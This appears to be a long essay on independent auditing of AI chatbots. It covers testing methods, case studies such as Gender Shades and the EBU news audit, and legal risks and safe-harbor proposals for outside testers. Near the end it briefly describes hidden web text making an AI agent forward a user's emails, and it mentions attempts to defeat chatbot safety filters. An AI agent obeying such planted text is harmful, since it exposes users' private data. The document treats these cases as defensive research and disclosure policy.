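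Bank supervision has its own failures. Hill pointed out that examiners have missed major collapses and that critics often accuse them of getting too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which favors large companies that can afford it. The government can also weaken examiners' powers. Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands* reports that a new US rule narrows what examiners can criticize, although the head of the FDIC, a bank regulator, says this will focus their work rather than weaken it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to drop recent limits on criticism because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI. Politicians can at least debate such a rule publicly, whereas a developer can change an evaluator's contract without public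 scrutiny.

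## Testing without the developer's permission

Outsiders can avoid a developer's conditions by testing only what is available to the public. They don't need approval and can publish what they like, but they can't see internal records or unreleased models.

Some auditors prefer to test without the developer's permission. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for it. One journalist told them that inside access "can actually be a trap" because it gives such a limited view, and that a system affects people through its outputs. An auditor from a civil society group complained that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things".

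### What the public can reach

The simplest method is to write a set of prompts, send them through an ordinary account and save the replies. This shows what the product did with those prompts on that date. For large sets, auditors often use an API, which lets software send requests straight to the model, but an API may lack features of the consumer product. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) studied the privacy risks of AI agents that remember their users, and the APIs did not include long-term memory. The researchers therefore logged in by hand to invented accounts on five companies' websites, then used software they had written to open chats, type the prompts and record the answers.

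*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a test of nine chatbots through an API, in which a language model played vulnerable users in conversations of up to ten turns. The results are better evidence about the models than about the apps, because the apps may add their own instructions and filters.

An auditor can also compare answers using sock puppets, which are test accounts that pose as particular users. As in a paired housing test, the journalist investigating dieting advice could open two accounts that differ only in the stated age and repeatedly ask the same questions from both. A consistent difference in the answers would be strong evidence that the chatbot treats teenagers differently. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that audits with real users don't allow this kind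 of control.

The accounts have to look real to the company. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers connected their accounts through residential internet addresses in the United States and set the language and time zone to match. TikTok banned only one account, whose connection showed the wrong location. Making the accounts resemble real people is harder. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that a tester can vary every input and still produce combinations that no actual user has.

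Real users can instead donate data, for example by installing a browser tool that records what a platform shows them. Mozilla's YouTube Regrets project and the Markup's Citizen Browser worked this way. Donated data can show that real people encountered a problem. But people are more likely to donate a chatbot conversation if it alarmed them, so bad answers may be much more common among donations than overall. A project can reduce this bias by recruiting a varied panel in advance and collecting everything its members see.

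Leaked documents and court records are often the only outside evidence of what a company knew or intended. For example, the public learned from a whistleblower how Facebook had weighted angry reactions. If a government agency uses an AI system, freedom of information requests may also produce records about it. But leakers and lawyers choose documents that support their case, so an auditor who finds an alarming email should look for the reply before treating the email as company policy.

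An auditor who downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access without asking anyone. She can fine-tune it and examine its layers, and the developer can't alter or withdraw her copy. But the developer's own chatbot may combine the same model with hidden instructions, filters and a search engine. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends that anyone auditing a copy of a chatbot run at least a small test by hand on the real one to check that the two behave similarly.

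### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did more than any other audit to show what outsiders could achieve. It tested software sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru found that two existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist decided the skin types.

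The services were right about 88 to 94 percent of the time overall. The error rate was at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men but 20.8 to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

The European portraits tended to be sharper, so the companies could have blamed the photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, since these were of consistent quality and showed a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors in this group were on darker-skinned women. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, but the audit needed only publicly available services.

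In December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the companies' names removed. They published it with the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
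|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions of their software within seven months, and IBM did so in 66 days. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, so the companies probably hadn't just tuned them to the test. But they could have collected similar portraits from the parliaments' websites.

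The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence that naming companies works, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and their error rates may have fallen as well. The speed of the named companies' updates is more persuasive. So is the finding that the group the audit had highlighted saw the largest improvements, although that group also had the most room for improvement.

### Four assistants and the news

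The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC in 2025 to test how AI assistants answer questions about current events. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

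They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as citing an article that didn't support the claim. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, and the other three had them in 30 to 37 percent.

The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that Reuters asked the companies for comment. The companies could reasonably object that the broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers, want more control over how the assistants use their articles, and had their own journalists do the rating. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which most people wouldn't do. Many broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants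 had material they would usually lack.

A journalist who disliked AI in general would mark all four assistants down. With the assistants' names hidden, this strictness wouldn't bias the comparison between them, but it could still raise the 45 percent figure. EBU gave all reviewers the same definitions and examples, and had project teams check every significant problem the reviewers reported.

The BBC had run a similar test several months earlier. On its own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent to 37 percent between the two rounds. The assistants may well have improved, but some of the drop may have come from easier questions. The organizers had to choose the second set further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants.

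### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X sent its chatbot, Grok, large numbers of requests to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count the images it made for real users without having to prompt it themselves.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analyzes 20,000 of the images, collected for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, without filtering by content. A Google model labeled them, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000. Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH used an OpenAI model to label its sample and that people checked every image the model had classified as showing a child. For the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Conger, Freedman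 and Thompson used two AI models to examine 525,000 images and reviewed a selection by hand.

| Who counted | Dates of the images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | December 29 to about January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million in eleven days |

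The results differ partly because they rest on different definitions. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, including men and children. The dates also affect the results because requests surged after December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls X, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Even the lowest total works out at about 8,300 images an hour, compared with about 11,400 for CCDH. The researcher Genevieve Oh separately counted about 6,700 an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

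CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also did not look at the prompts. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH's total therefore doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok invented. The total doesn't measure how many people Grok undressed without their consent, which was the main complaint.

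X and Musk's AI company, xAI, did not respond to the New York Times' request for comment. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

Around January 9, X limited image generation on its network to paying users, and about a week later it said it would stop the Grok account there from putting real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports a second measurement, from January 13 and 14, in which fewer than 10 percent of images showed people in minimal clothing. Some of the drop may be due to a change in who requested images. Verified users requested 22 percent of the images before the restriction and nearly all of them afterward, and they may have wanted different kinds of images than other users did.

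The audits also don't deserve all the credit, because French authorities had opened an investigation on January 2, three days before AI Forensics published its first report. Grok's separate app and website continued to produce sexual images. People used them in private, so nobody outside the company could count those images in the same way.

### How these audits go wrong

An auditor can greatly raise or lower a failure rate through the choice of prompts. In the news audit, the six questions that gave the assistants the most trouble produced significant problems in an average of 44 percent of answers, excluding problems with sourcing, compared with 15 percent for the six easiest. "Is Trump starting a trade war?" produced such problems in 48 percent of answers, and a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup did so in 9 percent.

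The EBU guarded against cherry-picking by taking popular searches and choosing the ones that most broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty. An auditor can use deliberately difficult prompts to test whether a safeguard can fail, but she shouldn't present the result as the failure rate in ordinary use. She can respond to accusations of cherry-picking by finalizing her prompts before the test and publishing all of them.

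Companies also update their products during and after a test. The news audit collected its answers in May and June 2025, when free ChatGPT users got GPT-4o by default. By the time the report came out in October, free users got a version of GPT-5, so OpenAI could fairly have called the result out of date. Google would have had a weaker case for saying the same about Gemini, which did worst, because its default model had not changed.

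To notice an update to the model during the test, an auditor can run the same prompts at the beginning and end. If she is comparing two kinds of user, she should alternate between them. If she tested all the teenagers in the first week and all the adults in the second, she could mistake the effect of an update for discrimination.

Language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that produces a dangerous answer once may not do so when someone else tries it. The company may then dismiss the journalist's screenshot as a fluke or a forgery. The journalist should ask each question many times, report how often the model failed, and save the full conversations with dates and settings.

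Evidence can also disappear before anyone checks it. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) recorded the posts shown to test accounts on TikTok and Instagram, then looked for them through the platforms' official research APIs. The API queries were made weeks or months later, when users or the platforms had removed some posts, so a missing post did not prove that the API was incomplete.

Even a careful audit based on prompts usually can't show how often real users encounter a problem. The 45 percent figure is the share of bad answers to 30 equally weighted questions, with each broadcaster contributing about the same number of answers. Users may see fewer errors if they mostly ask simple questions, or more if they mostly ask about breaking news. Only the company has the logs needed to measure how often users see errors, unless the product posts its answers in public, as Grok did on X.

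### What outside auditors lack

Ojewale and colleagues also catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI. More than 180 helped people set or manage standards, and more than 110 measured a system's performance. Only two helped auditors communicate their results, and about a dozen helped people campaign for changes afterward. The researchers found no public registry of audit reports, so an auditor may not know that someone has already tested the same product.

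One of auditors' most frequent complaints was that data is hard to get. The companies that own AI systems and platforms built most of the tools that give controlled access to them, and applicants often have to explain in advance what they want to investigate. A journalist wanted the law to require an "inspectability API" that would let researchers test a platform with different user profiles and locations. Without one, auditors collect data themselves with software that breaks whenever a website changes, and then they have to clean it. One government auditor said that figuring out what the data meant was 90 percent of the job.

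Outsiders may not know which systems to examine, because companies and agencies don't always disclose where they use AI. People harmed by these systems could help identify them, but auditors had few tools for finding and working with those people, and worried about exploiting them. Several auditors wanted companies to be required to disclose their systems, including the versions in use and the results of past audits.

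The researchers found interviewees in North America and Europe, mostly through their own contacts, and stopped searching for tools in September 2023. Since then, language models have made some of the work easier. Auditors can use them to operate test accounts and label hundreds of thousands of images, which small organizations could hardly have done by hand. But auditors now often depend on AI companies for their tools. Bouchaud and CCDH could use models from Google and OpenAI because they were investigating a competitor. An auditor who wanted to count harmful images made by Google's software would need a labeling model that Google didn't control.

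## Legal risk and safe harbor for unapproved testing

An outsider who tests an AI product without permission often breaks the company's terms of service, which may ban automated data collection, undisclosed accounts or attempts to get around safeguards. The company can close her account, sue her for breach of contract, or accuse her of computer misuse or of bypassing copyright protection. If she criticizes the company publicly, it may also demand her documents in a lawsuit against someone else. Since 2020, US courts have made the computer-misuse claim much harder to bring, but companies can still close accounts without going to court.

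### Closed accounts

AI companies' terms generally let them close the account of anyone who breaks the rules, and the 2024 review of seven companies found that few let users appeal. Losing an account matters more for AI than for most online services. Longpre and colleagues point out that anyone can use a search engine or read many social media posts without an account, whereas the leading AI models require one and show each user only her own conversations. A researcher may also need the same account for unrelated work, which could be interrupted if a risky project gets the account closed.

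Facebook's dispute with researchers at New York University shows how effective closing accounts can be. In the researchers' project, the Ad Observatory, volunteers installed a browser tool that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its official ad archive. Facebook said that the tool collected data about people who had not consented, and that a privacy order from the FTC required it to act. The researchers denied collecting private information about users. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook never sued, so no court decided whether the project was lawful.

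### Breach of contract

A company that sues for breach of contract usually has to show that the breach cost it money. A journalist's questions about dieting cost a developer almost nothing to answer. The developer loses more if customers read the journalist's article and leave. X, the social network, tried to recover that kind of loss from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that later counted Grok's images.

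The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) accepted X's terms when it opened an account in 2019. Those terms banned scraping (automatically copying data from a website) without X's consent, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's order in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*. CCDH scraped posts and published reports on hate speech. X sued in 2023, seeking compensation for lost advertising. Nayar, writing with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, notes that X alleged both breach of contract and computer misuse.

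Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit against CCDH in March 2024. Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor* reports that Breyer found X "far more concerned about CCDH's speech than it is its data collection methods". X wanted damages for the harm to its reputation but had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH's reports were false.

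X appealed, arguing that its complaint was about unlawful access to its data and that CCDH was an activist organization trying to hurt X's business rather than gather news, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. At a hearing around the end of September 2026, the appeals judges seemed unconvinced. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information.

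Even if the dismissal stands, critics sued elsewhere may not get the same protection. CCDH relied on California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants quickly end lawsuits aimed at their speech on public issues. Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise* explains that federal courts disagree about whether they can apply such state laws: the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, still allows it, but the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, does not. X's terms have sent most disputes to Texas courts since late 2024, so its next critic may have to defend a lawsuit there. The Ninth Circuit also weakened the protection in an October 2025 ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* reports that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion can no longer appeal immediately and may have to pay for the rest of the case first.

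A company might also do better with a narrower claim, such as one for the cost of handling the scraping or for an order to stop it. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that the data company hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms by scraping profiles and through its contractors' use of fake accounts. Earlier that year, an appeals court doubted that scraping public profiles was computer misuse. But contract claims over scraping don't always succeed. Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reports that X lost another case partly because of copyright law.

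Some AI companies openly threaten users in their terms. Longpre and colleagues quote Midjourney's warning to anyone whose deliberate copyright infringement costs it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Some contractual risk remains even when researchers download a model. Meta's license for Llama 2, for example, ended if someone used the model's outputs in certain intellectual property lawsuits.

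### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Companies can also sue under it. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorized access, a tester who gave a false age could be committing a crime.

Two decisions make that reading unlikely. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics who wanted to use fictitious accounts to test job websites for discrimination sued the government because they feared prosecution. They included Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote the 2014 proposal for algorithm audits, and Christo Wilson, who later led the pymetrics audit. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that violating a public website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA's ban on unauthorized access. The judge dismissed the case because the planned research wasn't a crime, without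 deciding whether the Constitution protected it. The ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) does bind other courts. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database, which he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse access they already have.

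Asking a chatbot forbidden questions from an ordinary account looks more like misuse of permitted access than entry to a closed area. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can make an area off limits or only a technical barrier can. It is also unclear whether defeating a chatbot's safety filter with a prompt counts as getting past a technical barrier. The risk is probably lowest for a journalist who asks ordinary questions and higher for someone who opens a new account after the company has banned her.

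The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk further in 2022 by telling prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the vulnerability-reporting company HackerOne, thinks the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. The policy defines good-faith security research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", and racial bias in a hiring model may be neither. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

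Longpre and colleagues note that when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to get claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its products to obtain evidence. OpenAI made the allegation in its own defense rather than in a computer-misuse suit, but other newspapers could reasonably expect the same accusation.

### A copyright exemption that researchers didn't get

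Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as encryption on a film. Companies can sue violators, and some violations for profit are crimes. Every three years, the government considers exemptions. Security researchers already had one, and in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to let people study bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too.

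The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. NTIA supported an exemption similar to the one for security research. In its letter to the Copyright Office (NTIA, 2024), the agency complained that companies had used access controls for purposes unrelated to copyright, including resisting research that could reveal flaws in their products.

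The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Library of Congress followed its advice. In the Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the head of the office accepted that the research was important but found that section 1201 was not blocking it. Researchers had complained that companies could revoke their accounts, limited their queries, and blocked their prompts. Those problems came from the companies' control of their platforms and their terms of service, so an exemption would not have solved them. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) quotes the office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, as saying the decision was not a judgment on the research itself.

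The refusal partly helps testers. A researcher sued for getting around a chatbot's safeguards could cite the Copyright Office's finding that the conduct described to it did not appear to involve section 1201. A court could still disagree, and the finding doesn't cover every method. An auditor who breaks a video site's protection to copy its videos, for example, faces more legal risk. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that a judge let video makers proceed with a suit accusing TikTok's owner of getting around YouTube's protections to collect training data. The office said that Congress might wish to act on AI research, and invited researchers to return in the next round if they could show that section 1201 was obstructing them.

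### Demands for documents

A critic can also get drawn into someone else's lawsuit. In US federal cases, each side can send a *subpoena*, a legal demand for relevant documents, to people outside the case. The recipient can object or ask a judge to narrow it, but usually needs a lawyer to do so.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups called the subpoenas overly broad and intimidating. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two in August, one on the AI safety group Encode and one on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered both to Calvin's home at dinnertime.

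Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to intimidate its critics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that Encode had sided with Musk and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors had ties to the groups. He also said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments, and according to a news report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode and any communications with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed. But Calvin also said OpenAI had demanded private messages about SB 53, the California AI law Encode supported, and those messages are harder to connect to Musk's lawsuit. Whatever OpenAI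 intended, a small group had to spend time and money responding, and other critics could see that.

These groups were campaigning for regulation rather than testing models. An auditor who received a similar demand would have more to lose, because her files might identify sources or reveal test questions she wanted to reuse.

### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a commitment that good-faith testing won't lead to a lawsuit or a closed account. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer both protections voluntarily. They would cover research into any flaw, including attempts to produce outputs that the company's rules forbid.

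| | Legal promise | Account promise |
|---|---|---|
| What the company agrees to | It won't sue over good-faith research | It won't suspend or restrict accounts used for that research |
| What the researcher must do | Obey the law and the company's policy on disclosing flaws | The same, and get approval from an outside body or register the project first |
| Who judges good faith | Ultimately a court, after the research | The outside body in advance, or the company, ideally with an independent appeal |

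According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary of the proposal, researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. A disclosure policy usually adds rules on when to tell the company about a flaw and how long to wait before publishing.

The most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, because a researcher can't rely on protection that the company can withdraw if it dislikes her results. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered legal protection for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who deserved it.

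For companies unwilling to let outside bodies approve researchers, Longpre and colleagues proposed advance registration instead. It would work as follows:

1. The researcher registers her name, institution, account key, topics and timetable.
2. If the company's systems flag her account, the company looks for a registration. It may suspend the account if there isn't one.
3. If there is one, the company checks whether she belongs to a recognized research institution, whether her prompts match her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw without notice.
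4. If she passes these checks but the company is still concerned, it can suspend the account and must give its reasons to her institution or supervisor.
5. If she appeals, she should get a decision within a fixed period such as 30 days.

The fourth step makes the account promise weaker than it appears, since a company could interrupt a registered project for a month. That may not hurt a university study much, but a journalist could miss the election he was writing about.

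The legal promise binds only the company that makes it, and it can't protect anyone from prosecution. This is a serious problem for people who test image generators, because producing some kinds of image is a crime whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to give clear guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for such testing.

### Would a safe harbor protect misusers?

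Someone who wanted instructions for making a weapon could claim to be testing the model's safeguards, and a company that had promised not to close researchers' accounts might hesitate to close that person's account. Longpre and colleagues reply that conduct would be judged afterward, and anyone who had broken the law or the disclosure policy would lose protection. The company could still sue them or close their account. Longpre and colleagues also argue that the present rules mostly deter honest people, so criminals keep exploiting flaws that researchers are afraid to study.

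This answer is strong for the legal promise, because a lawsuit comes after the event and a misuser who can't show good faith gains nothing from the promise. It is weaker for accounts, because a company closes an account to prevent harm, and a later finding of bad faith can't take back instructions the model has already given. Registration and an institution's backing would screen out most impostors. The company could also apply its strictest blocks to everyone on a few subjects, such as biological weapons, and protect testing on the rest. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that others may weigh the risks differently and that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

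### Reporting a flaw

Both promises depend on a disclosure policy, but in 2024 researchers often didn't know whom to tell about an AI flaw or how long to wait. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposed a common system. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarize the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The researcher would fill in a standard form that identified the system, gave the dates and times, described the flaw and how to reproduce it, and named the policies it violated. Tags would help the company decide what to fix first. If the flaw was a bad output, she should also report how often it occurred, for example that 12 of 200 relevant prompts produced dangerous advice. A company would find that rate of 6 percent, with a margin of error from about 3 to 10 percent, much harder to dismiss than a single screenshot.

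The form would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward it to everyone who needed it. That could include other developers, app makers, companies that host models, and government agencies, and later the public. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, and many apps use a model made by someone else, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves other developers and apps exposed.

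Longpre and Appel do not set a fixed deadline for publication. The center would choose a suitable delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time. This is better than letting the developer decide, because a developer could block publication by repeatedly extending the delay. But researchers would be safer with a maximum delay. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days before publishing a flaw, and the center could use a similar limit unless it found that publication would put people in danger.

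The case for delaying publication depends on who could use the information. If an article explains how to make a model give weapon instructions, criminals can copy the method, so it makes sense to let the company fix the flaw first. But parents benefit from knowing at once that a chatbot gives dieting advice to teenagers who simply ask for it, and an article reporting this teaches readers little that they could misuse.

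### What companies have adopted

In 2024, OpenAI went further than most companies by extending its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope was unclear. It did so after seeing an early draft of the safe harbor proposal. A year later, Stanford HAI still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

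In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard terms that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. These terms come close to the legal promise of 2024. The safe harbor covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests an app built on another company's model may need both companies to adopt it.

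HackerOne's announcement did not name any company that had adopted the terms. It mentioned Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer. Uptake of HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research suggests that adoption may be slow. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account, or 29 percent, had adopted the older safe harbor by about three and a half years after its launch. The count does not cover the AI version or programs that this account couldn't see.

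OpenAI has also begun to pay for reports of some safety problems. Its Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) covers problems that could lead to serious abuse or harm even if they aren't security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the program excludes tricks that only make a model rude or reveal information anyone could easily find. OpenAI's separate biology program offers $50,000 for a single method that defeats all the relevant safeguards, but people have to apply and be selected through what OpenAI describes as a rolling process. These programs reward outsiders for finding the problems OpenAI wants to know about, so a study of political bias or bad medical advice may not qualify.

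Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, protects testing done for the sole purpose of finding a reportable vulnerability, and limits researchers to what they need to do to prove it exists. They must not reveal a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. That request is reasonable for a security hole, but if the finding were about the company's conduct, it would give Anthropic some control over when the public heard about it.

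### Three testers

Suppose a company adopted both of the 2024 promises in full. Its effect on three testers would be very different.

A security researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make a company's AI agent forward a user's private emails. She registers the project through her university, tests only her own accounts, reports the flaw and waits for a fix. The safe harbor was designed for researchers like her, and the Justice Department's policy probably covers her too. She would lose protection if she read a stranger's emails to demonstrate the flaw.

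The journalist investigating dieting advice opens two accounts under invented names, one with a false age. He doesn't register because the company would learn what he was testing, but this leaves the company free to close both accounts. He has probably broken the contract, though the company would struggle to show a loss from the test itself. *Van Buren* and *Sandvig* make a computer-misuse claim unlikely if he only asks questions. He might ask the company for comment two days before publication, but a disclosure policy could require a much longer wait. If he published before it ended, he would also lose the safe harbor's legal promise.

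A campaign group that uses software to collect thousands of a chatbot's answers and publishes them without notice would be in a similar position to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). The group's best protection is that its report is true and concerns a public issue, but it may have to pay lawyers to make that argument, possibly in a court that doesn't apply anti-SLAPP laws.

| Risk | Security researcher | Journalist | Campaign group |
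|---|---|---|---|
| Closed account | Mostly protected, with a right of appeal | Exposed | Exposed |
| Contract claim | Protected | Exposed if he skips the required notice | Exposed |
| Computer-misuse or copyright claim | Protected from the company's lawsuits | Low risk for ordinary questions | Depends on how it collected the answers |
| Demand for documents | Exposed | Some protection for sources in many states | Exposed |

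A safe harbor doesn't change the last row, because a company that promises not to sue a tester can still subpoena her in another case. The company could also promise not to seek a tester's unpublished files unless a judge first finds that the company needs them.

The journalist and the campaign group would also be safer if companies required advance notice only for findings that would help an attacker. They could file their plans and records with an outside body to show good faith without warning the company, but the company would first have to agree to accept that evidence.

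## Access that the law can compel

A safe harbor protects a tester from the company, but it doesn't entitle her to see the company's records. A law can grant that access by letting a public authority decide what the company must hand over and to whom. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does this for social media and search engines. Before the DSA, platforms shared data with researchers voluntarily, as Facebook did with the dataset that left out half its US users. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the DSA as moving beyond collaboration on terms that suited both sides.

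### How a vetted researcher gets data

Article 40 of the DSA applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, which average more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must share non-public data with *vetted researchers*, whom a regulator has approved. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lays down the procedure, which opened on October 29, 2025:

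1. A researcher applies to carry out a specific project. She must belong to a research organization, declare that she is independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, explain how she will protect the data and promise to publish her results free of charge.
2. She describes the data and explains why she needs it to study a "systemic risk" or the company's efforts to reduce one. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list illegal content, discrimination, and harm to elections or children among these risks.
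3. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the application. She can file it in her own country, but the coordinator where the company is based makes the decision. It has 80 working days and must give reasons if it needs longer.
4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a formal request that sets a deadline and specifies how the researcher will see the data.
5. The company has 15 days to object. According to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, it can do so only because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also propose another way to give access.
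6. If the coordinator rejects the objection, the company can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides can't agree.

The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, points out that much of the work falls to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the regulator tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough.

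The regulation's examples of what researchers can request include records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalized recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. Companies must publish a catalogue of their data, but researchers can also request data that isn't in it. Companies must also supply any documents researchers need to understand the data. A log of changes could have warned academics in the 2020 election study that Facebook had altered its algorithm partway through.

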